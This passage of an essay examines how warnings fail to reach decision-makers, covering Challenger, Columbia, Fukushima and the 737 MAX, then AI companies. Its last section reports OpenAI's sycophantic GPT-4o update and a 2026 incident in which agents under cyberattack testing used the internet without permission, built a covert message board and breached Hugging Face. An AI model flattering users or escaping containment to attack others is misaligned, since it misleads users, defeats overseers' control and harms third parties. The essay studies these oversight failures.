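When the call resumed, Kilminster said that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. As in the conformity experiments, the silence was poor evidence of agreement. The people at Marshall and Kennedy had not heard the argument in Utah, so they could not tell that the engineers still objected.

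Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, with its O-rings at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### What the people at the top heard

Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, both had the authority to stop the launch. Neither they nor the launch director knew that Thiokol had objected. Mulloy and Reinartz had telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the rings. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the launch broke no written temperature rule and that his level of management had resolved the issue.

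At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas saw the signed recommendation to launch. He testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it, and the launch director said he would have waited until it was 53°F. Both men said this after the accident, when it was easy to say. But the messages they relied on were clearly incomplete, and Lucas did not learn how Thiokol had reached its final answer.

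### Having to prove that it would fail

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly. On the night of the conference, Boisjoly felt that Thiokol had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that its equipment was not. Lund had the same impression, though he said he recognised the switch only days later. He told the Rogers Commission that the group had tried to find a way to prove the motor would fail, but could not.

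The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that he couldn't have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not. From the evidence, an honest engineer could only have described the risk, for example by saying that the seals were "much more likely to leak than on any earlier flight". Because the engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, a statement like that counted as inconclusive.

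Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), could not predict whether the ice would hit the vehicle. One of its vice-presidents testified that he had told NASA Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's managers thought they had made their opposition clear. Aldrich recalled them saying that the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, and he went ahead.

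The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. But it also said that NASA seemed to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ambiguity and this requirement made each other worse, because Rockwell needed to give a clear "no" and never did.

The managers had some grounds for their questions. Thiokol had fired test motors on the ground at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F without damaging a ring, and Mulloy cited two laboratory tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F. However, before the ground firings, technicians had smoothed the putty that protected the rings, which they could not do on a shuttle, and the laboratory tests did not use a real joint. This evidence therefore had limits too, which weakened the case for launching.

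### The flights without damage

According to the Rogers Commission, when managers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage, they compared only the flights that had damaged rings. There were seven such flights, counting only damage in the joints between segments.

| Ring temperature (°F) | 53 | 57 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of damage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

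Among the flights with O-ring damage, the coldest had the most damage but the warmest had the second most, so there is no obvious pattern. In *Challenger*, Cherry wonders whether people would have seen a pattern if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

The flights without damage change the picture, because all of them were warm.

| Ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
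|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

(The commission counted 20 warm flights, but one set of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because someone who searches data for a pattern can usually find one. But engineers already had reason to expect this one, because cold rings had failed to spring back in tests.

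Statisticians can also estimate how the risk to each ring changed with temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists how many of the six main rings in these joints suffered damage on each flight. (His count for the 53°F flight is two, because the third incident involved a backup ring.) Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, gives this formula for the chance p of damage to a ring at temperature T:

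ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

The chance of damage to each O-ring is about 3% at 75°F and 26% at 53°F. At 31°F it is 82%, so NASA should have expected damage to about five of the six rings.

A damaged ring could still seal, as happened on all seven flights with damage. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to estimate the probability that a joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F. They put it at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

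These estimates are uncertain. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the formula extends the trend by 22 degrees, and the flight data can't show whether the trend continues that far. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this an enormous extrapolation. An honest report that night might have said that the risk was probably several times higher than usual, and that nobody could say how much higher. Lund had originally made much the same point without statistics when he advised NASA not to fly outside its experience.

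### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers for presenting their evidence badly. In *Visual Explanations* he argued that their 13 charts never showed temperature and damage together and left out 92% of the temperature data. He also thought they invited the awkward comparison with the 75°F flight by focusing on soot, whereas erosion would have made the cold flight look much worse. Had they drawn the right chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

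Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied to Tufte in the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a lecture first given in 1996. Their main point is that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart, because they had ring temperatures for only two shuttle flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for more data in September 1985 and received none. Air temperatures would not have been enough, since the air was about 66°F when the flight with 53°F rings took off.

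They also defend the engineers' attention to soot. An eroded ring has usually sealed and held, but soot behind a ring shows that gas got past before it sealed. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in time, so soot was the more relevant sign. On the 53°F flight it was jet black and covered wide arcs of two joints, while on the 75°F flight it was light grey and covered much less.

Their last objection, that Tufte mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, seems weaker. After the accident, the Rogers Commission listed a joint temperature for every flight, which made a consistent chart possible.

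The reply answers the charge of incompetence, though Boisjoly was defending his own conduct. It is also hard to reconcile with Dalal and colleagues' statement that the chart of damaged flights played an important part in the discussion, since the engineers knew only two of the temperatures. Either way, nobody on the call saw the undamaged flights plotted against temperature.

Tufte may still be right that a chart of all the flights would have persuaded NASA, but this can't be tested. A manager could have looked at the chart and pointed out that all four cold flights had landed safely. Boisjoly could not supply the numbers he was asked for, and NASA, which could have gathered the temperatures, had not sent them to him.

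### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his own appendix to the commission's report, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

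The shuttle's record before Challenger could not justify the managers' figure. For 24 safe flights, the calculation that the release manager used for her 300 clean runs gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a shuttle per flight. Even if the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time, so the record was almost as likely under their estimate as under the managers'. The accident was much better evidence, because a loss somewhere in the first 25 flights had a 22% chance under the engineers' estimate and about a 1 in 4,000 chance under the managers'. By the time NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

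Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have deliberately exaggerated to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers, which would be overprecision. He did not claim to know which was right.

Feynman also criticised how managers calculated safety margins. They argued that because gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring, the ring had a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge where a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam should not crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

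### Foam on Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. According to NASA (2011), a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long and 18 inches wide broke off the external fuel tank after 81.7 seconds and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. The foam made a hole in the wing's leading edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed it.

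Early in the programme, designers considered falling foam dangerous, since parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But shuttles kept landing safely even though foam kept falling. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, estimates that foam came off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers came to see foam damage as something to repair after landing.

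Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had recorded the damage. *Decision Making at NASA*, another chapter by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. The first went to a manager who agreed to look into it. One of the others came from the engineers studying the strike, but it went through the engineering department instead of the managers running the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, checked with colleagues to find out who needed the pictures. She did not trace the request back to the engineers, and she ended the effort to get the pictures.

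The engineers therefore had to calculate the likely damage. They used a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Researchers had calibrated it with pieces of about three cubic inches, and the foam was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted that the foam could cut right through a tile. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests, but those tests had used small pieces. For the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, where the hole was, they relied on a formula based on ice impacts.

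The team concluded that the shuttle could land safely, but it listed the uncertainties in its analysis. In the title of one slide, it wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the predictions were probably too pessimistic. At the bottom of the same slide, it wrote that the strike was far outside the test data, and compared a volume of 1,920 cubic inches with three in the tests. A manager who had heard the presentation then told Ham's team that the analysis showed no danger to the flight. Ham repeated that conclusion to the meeting without the engineers' reasons for doubting it, and added that there might be repairs to do after landing.

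Managers reversed the engineers' conclusion in the Challenger case, whereas Columbia's debris team itself gave its superiors the wrong answer they wanted to hear. The team knew its answer was weak and had asked for pictures, but it had to show a need for them first. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that only the pictures could have supplied that evidence. As with Challenger, the people who had doubts were required to prove there was danger, in this case before they could get the pictures.

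Looking for damage during the flight might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had learned of the hole early in the flight. It concluded that it might have been able to launch another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue them, though this would have been risky and would have required everything to go right.

### Suppressed warnings or routine decisions

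The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It was also troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems inside the centre. On this reading, Thiokol's managers had an incentive to please NASA, and Marshall's managers had an incentive to keep to the schedule.

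Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, offers a different explanation. She argues that managers and engineers had followed NASA's procedures for years while treating each new kind of damage as acceptable, because the previous flight had landed safely. She did not find that managers had knowingly taken a forbidden risk. Vaughan coined the term normalisation of deviance for this case. By January 1986, flying with damaged rings was an approved and documented practice. NASA also expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, so anyone presenting at a launch review could expect a challenge like Mulloy's. Hardy testified that the questioning that night was no harsher than usual.

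Much of the evidence fits her account. Thiokol engineers had helped to write the justifications for flying, and in February 1985 the company told Marshall that the O-ring damage was "not desirable but is acceptable". McDonald argued strongly against the launch, but the month before it he had signed a letter asking NASA to stop tracking the O-ring problem as an open issue, a request Mulloy rejected. Headquarters also knew about the erosion, because Thiokol and Marshall had briefed it in August 1985.

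Other evidence is harder to explain this way. After the nozzle ring failed in 1985, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, barring shuttle flights until NASA had dealt with the problem. He waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to Aldrich's level. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one. So at least one rule that should have carried the warning upwards failed, whether because people at Marshall concealed the problem or because they no longer saw it as serious.

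Both explanations can be partly true. Years of safe landings may have made the risk seem normal, and the schedule may have made it convenient not to question that. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Replacing managers could help if they hid a warning they believed, but if they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, their replacements would probably learn to think the same.

Columbia offers a rough test of whether a few bad managers were the main cause, because NASA had changed its managers and its safety organisation after Challenger. The second accident makes that explanation unlikely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two histories and adopted Vaughan's term, concluding that foam strikes had become as normal as burned O-rings had been. Pressure from above may still have contributed, since NASA was also working to a tight schedule in 2003 to finish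 a stage of the International Space Station. The board blamed both NASA's reliance on past success and the barriers that kept engineers' disagreements from reaching the people in charge.

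## Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

Managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and at Boeing had years to deal with a troubling result, whereas the engineers who doubted the shuttle had only hours or days to make their case. No launch date forced the managers to decide what the result meant. In both companies it stayed in internal documents, and the regulator did not learn of it in time to act.

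### An estimate of 15.7 metres

TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stands on Japan's Pacific coast. According to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO first designed its defences for a water level of about 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, and TEPCO used it to raise the defences to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres.

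The method relied on records of past tsunamis. It included no earthquake in the sea off Fukushima because no recorded tsunami had started there. A government assessment of earthquake risk, also from 2002, suggested that such an earthquake was possible. The nuclear regulator asked TEPCO that year to simulate a powerful tsunami at the plant, and the company declined, according to court testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018).

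In 2008 TEPCO staff calculated the tsunami that would follow an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3 off Fukushima, like the one that struck further north in 1896. Japan Press Weekly reports that the calculated waves were between 8.4 and 15.7 metres high. That June, employees told Sakae Muto, then a deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could swamp the plant, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. TEPCO's board did not discuss the result. Yet an internal document from the same year called countermeasures "indispensable", according to Chiba's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*.

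TEPCO's defence is that the estimate was too uncertain to act on. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that it was a trial analysis assuming severe conditions, without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. TEPCO (2011) also recorded that in 2008 it received a draft paper on a tsunami that struck the region in the ninth century, and made a preliminary calculation from it too. The scientist behind the paper thought more surveys were needed before anyone applied it to the plant. McCurry reports in *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'* that TEPCO later told a court that even experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of an earthquake.

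These doubts were genuine, but they applied to the 5.7-metre figure as well. The official method left out earthquakes off Fukushima because nobody had recorded one, the mistake Altman and Bland warned doctors about. TEPCO kept its existing defences while it waited for the review, in effect treating the lower figure as correct until someone proved the higher one.

TEPCO had good reason to look for cheap protection against tsunamis while experts were still arguing about the risk. According to *Lessons from Fukushima*, by the campaign group Greenpeace International, a TEPCO team reported in 2007 that there was a 10% chance of a tsunami of six metres or more within 50 years, or about 1 in 475 each year. A common international target for existing reactors is less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Even if the team's estimate was 20 times too high, the yearly chance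 of a wave above the defences would have been about 1 in 9,500, close to that target. A six-metre wave would not necessarily have wrecked a reactor, so the estimate alone did not justify closing the plant.

TEPCO gave the regulator the 2008 results on 7 March 2011, at a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of up to about 15 metres into the plant. The flooding disabled the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

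The close match between the predicted tsunami height of 15.7 metres and the actual 15 metres makes the estimate look better than it was. The staff had assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, and the actual one, at magnitude 9.0, released about 11 times as much energy.

International House of Japan (2026) summarises the main investigations' findings. A commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". In 2012 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, suggested that a habit of questioning assumptions might have helped the company deal with the tsunami. The US National Research Council concluded in 2014 that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor. "Safety culture" is a broad diagnosis, though, and does not settle whether Muto's decision to ask for a review was unreasonable at the time.

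### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have had to consider that question, with differing results.

| Ruling | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Was the state liable to evacuees for failing to regulate TEPCO? | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did four former executives owe the company damages? | Yes, about 13 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were two former executives guilty of criminal negligence? | No |
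| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Did the four former executives owe the company damages? | No, overturning the 2022 ruling |
| Osaka District Court, September 2026 | Were TEPCO and the state liable to evacuees? | TEPCO was, for about 90 million yen; the state was not |
| Tokyo District Court, October 2026 | Was TEPCO liable to a group of 212 residents? | Yes, for 63 million yen |

The two rulings on what the executives owed the company disagree most directly. In the first, described in Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the district court found that TEPCO could have completed protective measures in about two years, and that the executives had done nothing for longer than that. The judges pointed out that TEPCO had already made rooms watertight in parts of the plant, and that other utilities had done the same at theirs.

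The High Court decided that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). A blog post, *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers* (2025), adds that the judges did not think the government's assessment gave managers enough reason to shut down all the reactors. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what acting on the estimate would have involved. Closing a plant that supplies electricity to millions of people requires strong evidence, but much weaker evidence could justify installing watertight doors.

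Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders who brought the case, called the High Court's ruling "logically flawed". MarketBeat reports his argument that nobody could ever be liable on this reasoning, because earthquakes and tsunamis still cannot be predicted. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. CNIC's *News Watch* reports that the same court had already acquitted Muto and another executive in the criminal case.

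The rulings on the state mostly avoid the question of whether the estimate was credible. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* summarises a 2024 High Court judgment which held that nobody had shown that intervening would have prevented the accident, whether or not officials could have foreseen the tsunami. *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists this judgment among eight that became final in January 2026. The Osaka court reasoned the same way in September, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

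The payments to evacuees also do not prove that TEPCO was negligent, because Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for the damage from an accident whether or not it was at fault. Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026) reports one such payment, from October.

The most recent rulings favour the executives, but they concern legal duties. Even if managers had no legal obligation to build a wall in 2008, they may have been unwise to wait until March 2011 to show the regulator the calculation.

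### Four seconds

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

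The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republican leaders called the report partisan (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Its tone is often harsh, but its main evidence about the pilots comes from Boeing's own documents.

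Boeing assumed that if MCAS switched on by mistake, pilots would take it for a familiar fault, in which a motor keeps moving the horizontal part of the tail, and respond within four seconds. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, included a similar assumption about that fault. An international team of regulators later found no studies supporting that assumption.

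Boeing could rate a false activation as "hazardous" only if pilots could be relied on to respond within these four seconds. Otherwise it was "catastrophic", meaning that people would probably die. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have been a strong argument for a second sensor.

Boeing had evidence on this by November 2012, when an engineer emailed colleagues about flight simulator tests. One test pilot, working closely with his colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that not all pilots would be quick enough and use the higher rating.

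One of the two pilots was too slow, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of pilots who would be that slow runs from about 1% to 99%. The test was far too small to show how common the problem was, but it showed that even a trained test pilot could be too slow. To be 95% confident that fewer than one pilot in 20 would react that slowly, Boeing would have needed about 60 pilots in a row to respond in time.

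Boeing's internal documents described the evidence more confidently. Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an MCAS requirements document stated that a "typical" reaction took about four seconds and that a slow one, taking more than ten seconds, would be catastrophic. Readers would probably assume that many pilots had reacted quickly and few slowly, but the email mentions one quick pilot and one slow one.

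A faulty sensor also sets off several other warnings in the cockpit. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that neither Boeing's simulator tests nor its safety assessment had covered the combined effect of these warnings, so even the pilot who reacted quickly in the tests had an easier task than the crews who died.

### What reached the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's work on the agency's behalf. At least four of them wrote, reviewed, approved or received the documents that mentioned the slow reaction. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record that it had shared the documents. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose the result.

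The test pilot's result did not reach the top of the 737 MAX programme either. Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved MCAS. He told investigators he had always known that the fault would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. But he said he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, did not know about the slow response either.

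The committee listed the test as an example of a "culture of concealment", but the evidence does not show that anyone decided to hide it. The documents repeated the finding almost word for word for three years, which suggests that people no longer saw it as news. That would be no more reassuring than concealment, but it would explain why Teal and Leverkuhn had not heard of the finding.

The evidence is better that Boeing deliberately limited what others knew about MCAS itself. In 2013 staff planned to describe it as part of an existing system, partly because calling it new could bring more FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version, and a few hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Pilots who did not know the system existed could not ask what would happen if it failed, as in the models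 of disclosure.

In December 2015 one of the authorised representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, engineers asked what a false reading would do. Participants at a meeting decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing told the committee its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques. On the flight that crashed in Indonesia, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

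Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong, according to CBS News. In its reply to the House report, Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully and had been working to strengthen its safety culture. The FAA told Aviation Week (*Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, 2020) that it had acted immediately after the first crash by issuing an emergency directive that restated the correct procedure, but the directive did not mention MCAS.

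### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

The authorised representatives acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% (about 200 people) said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Among all respondents, 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure.

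Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be right, since people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. He also said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained its managers in how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited its response.

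The survey makes it plausible that pressure kept people quiet about the simulator test, but cannot show that it did. It covered what representatives across Boeing felt, and nobody has published answers from the four who saw the MCAS documents.

Congress later required an independent review, which appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Over a year, a panel of experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel thought Boeing had reduced interference by moving the representatives into a separate organisation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings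 that decide who loses work in a downturn.

The panel also noted that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Some of the staff it interviewed said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so their answers may have been guarded. The panel did not publish a figure comparable to the 39%, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure had changed since 2016.

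Boeing said it supported the panel's work and had taken important steps but had more to do (The New York Times, *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*, 2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

### What accident cases can and cannot show

Unlike surveys and experiments, investigations like these can follow a single piece of information through an organisation and find where it stopped. They also reveal details nobody would think to ask about, such as how two simulator results became a "typical" reaction and a slow one. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that important results always reach the people in charge.

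Investigators choose cases after a disaster, so cases cannot show how often such results fail to get through or how much difference that makes. Suppose investigators study five accidents and find that in four of them managers had put off acting on an uncertain warning. How damning that is depends on what managers did with all the other warnings. The table shows two invented industries, each with 1,000 warnings and the same five accidents.

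| | Warnings | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry A**: managers put off acting | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| **Industry A**: managers acted | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| **Industry B**: managers put off acting | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| **Industry B**: managers acted | 800 | 1 | 0.125% |

Delay made no difference in industry A, but in industry B the accident rate was 16 times as high with delay as without it. The accident reports would look the same for both industries because they cover only the five disasters.

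Hindsight also distorts which warnings seem important. The House committee called one engineer's question "remarkably prophetic" and another "incredibly prescient". Its staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and knew which questions to look for because they already knew what had brought the aircraft down. The committee's report also describes Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, who warned in 2018 that the pace of production was endangering passengers. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash. If a manufacturing defect had been the cause, his warning would have seemed prophetic, and the question about the sensor might have gone unnoticed.

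According to Greenpeace International, TEPCO also dismissed two seismologists' concerns in the 1990s. A TEPCO representative said that if engineers allowed for every possible worst case, "nothing would get built". He was wrong about tsunamis, but the general problem he described is real. A company that acted on every alarming calculation would spend heavily on dangers that never came, and might neglect a worse one. When managers correctly overrule a warning, no disaster follows, so no commission reports that they were right.

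For a fair comparison, researchers would collect every serious concern that engineers raised at many companies over several years, before anyone knew how things would turn out. They would record how uncertain each concern was, who heard about it and what managers did. Experts who did not know the outcomes would judge how strong the evidence had been and how much a precaution would have cost. Researchers could then compare similar warnings that managers had treated differently.

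Japan's other nuclear plants offer a small first comparison, because utilities with access to the same government assessment made different decisions about watertight rooms. But even a good comparison of plants would include very few disasters, so researchers would probably need to study a more common outcome, such as whether later studies confirmed the warning or whether the feared fault appeared in service. Companies would also need to keep the warnings they had rejected and let outsiders read them.

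## AI companies: test results, warnings and incident reports

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of warnings they overruled or missed, usually after something has gone wrong. Employees have described some of the same events to journalists, mostly anonymously. Companies and employees both have reasons to shape the story, so outside evidence is especially useful where it exists.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

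In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched an update to its model. Automated tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Among expert staff who had spent time talking to the model, some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched the update. A week later it described the launch as "the wrong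 call".

Ratings measure whether people like an answer, and people often like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy could therefore raise the score that was supposed to reveal problems, and a larger trial would not have helped. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the new version, and believes this contributed to the fault.

The weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they also feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not report this. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers complain about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. A complaint then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to about 23%, and if no one complains, the chance falls to about 3%. A 23% chance could easily justify another week of testing.

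OpenAI promised that doubts like these could block future launches, even without precise measurements or when user trials looked good. Its testers would no longer need the solid data that workers at the technology company Detert and Edmondson studied believed they needed before speaking up. The promise is not evidence of what managers do when a tester is uneasy and a launch date is close.

OpenAI wrote this account itself, but the main point is believable because a company has little to gain by inventing a warning it overruled. The account leaves out how many testers had doubts and how many had none.

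### Signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. The test measured how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The table combines three accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the report; Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*; and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

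| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Work on the models continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed |
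| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

By 5 July two groups of staff had come across the message board, the team in late May and the responders on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know it existed. Their repairs happened to wipe it, and the agents soon built another. The people deciding whether it was safe to resume testing lacked facts that others in the company knew. Stasser and Titus's student groups had the same difficulty with facts that only one member knew. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the message board.

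The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. On-call staff deal with many alerts, and a company that stopped a test for every one would get little testing done. But pausing a test is much less disruptive than cancelling a product, so it should take less evidence to justify. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It added that it had the benefit of hindsight, which is fair, since its investigators knew which alerts had mattered.

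Forlini reports that even after the breach, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. This is supported by OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July, which asked whether OpenAI's data were safe. A company that knew it had caused a breach would be unlikely to ask the victim that, and Hugging Face could have contradicted the story.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. They read about 1,300 records of agents' work and published 91 pages on how the agents had behaved. Their investigation did not cover May and June, when staff saw the warning signs and carried on, so the account of what staff knew before the breach comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

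METR thanked OpenAI for its help and praised the arrangement as a precedent. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, was less satisfied. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes him pointing out that such groups have access only at OpenAI's discretion and want to keep it. Boeing's authorised representatives were in a similar position, since the company they checked paid them.

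### Warnings that reached executives

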